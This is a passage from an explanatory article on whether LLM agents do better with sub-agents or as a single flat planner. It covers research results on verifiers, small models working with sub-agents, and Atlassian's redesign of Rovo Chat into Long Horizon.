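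The delegated systems usually reached every source they needed, so lost information is only part of the explanation. Sourati and colleagues trace much of the drop in performance to how these systems judged and stated their answers. On ambiguous questions, flat investigators stated the assumptions behind their answer in 23% of runs, compared with 8% for delegated ones. On one set of multiple-choice questions that can have several correct options, Claude Opus 5.5 found 88% of the correct options as a flat agent and 76% with delegation. A planner that combines several short reports can easily drop an option or a qualification, although the study does not isolate this cause.

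The verifier approved 87% of the investigators' wrong answers. With GPT-6 Astra, it also rejected usable evidence, which led the planner to decline to answer 15.5% of the HybridDeepResearch tasks. One question asked whether any metropolitan area had more reports of identity theft than of fraud. The flat agent answered correctly in four calls. In the delegated version, the verifier rejected a table labeled "Fraud and Other" as a source on fraud, and after 41 calls the system reported that the answer could not be determined.

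Some of the benchmarks also credit agents for each expected step they complete. Delegation raised the investigators' score on this measure by 11 points while their final accuracy fell by five. A developer who monitors only whether agents consult the right sources could therefore mistake a harmful change for an improvement.

### Small models with sub-agents against a larger one

Delegation might also let a small model match a large one. Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, compared a delegating planner with 8 billion parameters to a flat planner with 32 billion, both from the Qwen3 family. The small planner had three sub-agents, one for web searches, one for running code and one for reading files. Instead of the full history, it read short records of earlier steps from a shared memory. The flat planner called the same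 tools directly and had no such memory.

The next table shows accuracy with the planner's reasoning switched on. The last column comes from a separate test in which the researchers removed the shared memory but kept the sub-agents.

| Test | 32B, flat | 8B, flat | 8B with sub-agents and memory | 8B with sub-agents only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (research questions) | 23.0% | 21.8% | 23.0% | 21.8% |
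| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 60.1% | 45.5% | 58.6% | 50.5% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 45.0% | 40.0% | 55.0% | 36.7% |
| MuSiQue (linked facts) | 15.0% | 13.0% | 14.0% | 18.0% |
| HLE (expert questions) | 6.5% | 3.0% | 4.0% | 2.5% |

The small system with sub-agents matched the large flat model on GAIA, beat it on AIME and came close on GPQA and MuSiQue. But the sub-agents can't explain the AIME result, because the small planner made no tool calls on that test with reasoning on. On GPQA, it made five calls across 198 questions. The last column suggests that the shared memory, or the way it organized the planner's prompt, explains the results on both tests.

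On GAIA, which needs tools more than the other benchmarks, the planner with sub-agents and shared memory answered two more of the 165 questions correctly than the flat 8B planner. Without the memory, the planner with sub-agents scored the same as the flat one. Sub-agents alone did better than the flat planner on GPQA and MuSiQue and slightly worse on AIME and HLE. Żywot and colleagues did not test a flat planner with the shared memory, so it is unclear whether the memory needs sub-agents to help.

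The design did save time and text. The small system took 8.5 seconds per question, compared with 24.8 for the flat 8B planner and 34.3 for the flat 32B planner. The memory may also account for much of this saving, because its records are shorter than a full history.

Studies disagree on whether a strong model helps more as the planner or in the sub-agents. On GAIA, the small planner scored 23.0%, 23.0% and 23.6% with sub-agents of 1.7, 8 and 32 billion parameters, so Żywot and colleagues conclude that the planner limits the system. On web research, Kim and colleagues found that a weak planner with strong sub-agents beat a strong planner with weak sub-agents in each of three model families, by two to five points on 100 questions. All of these mixtures scored below systems that used the strong model in every role. HTAA's accuracy also rose with the size of the model behind its sub-agents. The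 results may differ because Kim's sub-agents had more to do. They worked for several turns and made their own decisions, while each of Żywot's answered in a single turn.

### Why Atlassian replaced its sub-agents

Atlassian tried both designs in its production assistant, Rovo Chat. The assistant originally had a planner and one sub-agent per product, including Jira, Confluence and Slack. The planner divided each request among the sub-agents, which chose their own tools and returned summaries. Atlassian describes this design as a workaround for earlier models, which had trouble with long contexts and long lists of tools. It worked well for focused questions that took one or two tool calls.

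As users asked for longer tasks, the hand-offs became the main problem. A sub-agent received only a summary of the planner's task, and the planner received only a summary of the sub-agent's findings. Raw results, error messages and intermediate reasoning stayed with the sub-agent or were lost. As a result, the planner repeated searches, missed connections between products and often had to guess why a call had failed, so it could not recover properly. In the office assistant, for example, the calendar sub-agent might report only that it could not reserve a room. The planner would not know whether to try another time because the rooms were full or resend the request because the date was badly written.

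Maintenance also took a lot of work, because Atlassian had to adjust and test every sub-agent separately whenever it moved to a new model. HTAA and CAHL try to repair hand-offs by training the planner, or both levels, but a company that often switches between other companies' models would have to repeat that training too.

The replacement, Long Horizon, has one planner with one context, and the planner can run the tool-calling loop up to 150 times per request. Atlassian took the tools out of the sub-agents and gave each tool a name that includes its product, such as `jira__search_issues`. The planner now calls the tools directly and reads the raw results and errors.

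Atlassian expected hundreds of complete definitions to raise costs and make the planner worse at choosing tools, so it shows the planner two general tools for each product. One returns the complete schema of a named tool, and its description lists every tool in that product, one line each. The other runs a named tool. Atlassian also moved the sub-agents' specialist knowledge into a short guide to each product that the planner can read. The guides explain when to use each tool and describe common mistakes. The planner still sees the complete definitions of a few tools that it uses in almost every task, such as search.

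So Atlassian dropped its product sub-agents and kept tool routing. Under this design, the office assistant's planner would have 20 general tools for its ten products. If the summary of each tool in the catalogue took 20 tokens, the catalogue would take about 4,000 tokens instead of 100,000. The planner might need up to 12 extra calls to look up schemas for the contract-renewal task, though Atlassian reports that the guides usually make these lookups unnecessary. Atlassian does not report whether its planner became less reliable in long conversations, as Gaurav and colleagues' agents did with a similar arrangement.

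A language model judged that Long Horizon correctly answered 77% of a set of hard requests that each need at least two tool calls across products, compared with 71% for the old system. The old system was upgraded to newer models for this test, so better models do not explain the whole difference. In a live experiment with users, a measure of satisfaction based on ratings, rephrased questions and how sessions ended rose by 0.83%. Atlassian also reports a 23% relative improvement in completing Confluence tasks.

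None of these figures isolates the effect of removing the sub-agents, because Atlassian also raised the limit on steps from a few to 150, doubled the time limit from 10 to 20 minutes, let the planner reason longer on complex requests, and added written strategies for common kinds of research. The old system might have improved considerably with the same changes. The live gain is small and came from a version with more reasoning, although Atlassian describes its gains as statistically significant. The company does not give the number of test requests, so it is hard to tell how much of the six-point difference could be chance. When Bechard and colleagues repeated some of their evaluations of agents on business software three times, success rates had a standard deviation of 0.5 to 2.2 points.

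The new system is slightly slower to start on simple questions, and Atlassian is still working on that. Perceived waiting time fell by 37% because the system shows users its progress as it works, which a delegated system could also do.

### Where sub-agents still help

Atlassian still uses sub-agents for tasks that involve several lines of research. Investigating a rise in checkout errors, for example, might involve incident reports, software bugs, design documents, recent code changes and customer complaints. Long Horizon starts a copy of itself for each line of research. Each copy has its own context and the full tool-calling loop, and it returns a finished result. These copies divide the work by question, whereas the old sub-agents divided it by product, and the planner can now make ordinary calls directly.

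Working in parallel saves time when the parts of a task do not depend on one another. If five lines of research take one, two, two, three and four minutes, parallel copies of an agent finish in four minutes, while a single agent takes 12. In the study by Kim and colleagues, the gains on financial analysis came from tasks that divide in this way. Three newer models also did better with the centralized design on web research, where the older models had broken even. GPT-5.2 rose from 45% to 48%, Gemini 3 Pro from 36% to 44% and Gemini 3 Flash from 34% to 48%.

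The savings shrink as agents multiply, because the agents exchange more messages. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to the number of turns, which predicts about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten, compared with 7.2 for a single agent. These are rough estimates, because they fitted the curve to much smaller teams. In a separate test with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, and the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer in the decentralized design.

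Separate contexts can help even if the parts run one after another. Atlassian says it uses copies mainly because the evidence for all five lines of research would overwhelm a single context window. Its planner can also save space without a hand-off by trimming old results and reading them back when it needs them. A copy makes more sense when the planner needs only the conclusion, such as whether any design document mentions the checkout page. If a later call depends on a detail in the raw results, the planner is better off reading them itself.

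A planner can also check for mistakes when a sub-agent reports back. In the study by Kim and colleagues, single agents failed to use a fact they had already established at a rate of 15.8% to 25.2%. The rate was 8.3% for the centralized design, where the planner compared the sub-agents' reports. However, the centralized design also introduced misunderstandings between agents, at a rate of 1.8%, and its overall success rate was no higher.

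The verifier that approved 87% of wrong answers shows that a general instruction to review can miss most errors. The office assistant could instead require the database sub-agent to return the expiry date in a fixed field, along with the contract's identifier. Ordinary code could then compare the date with the original record before the planner schedules the meeting.
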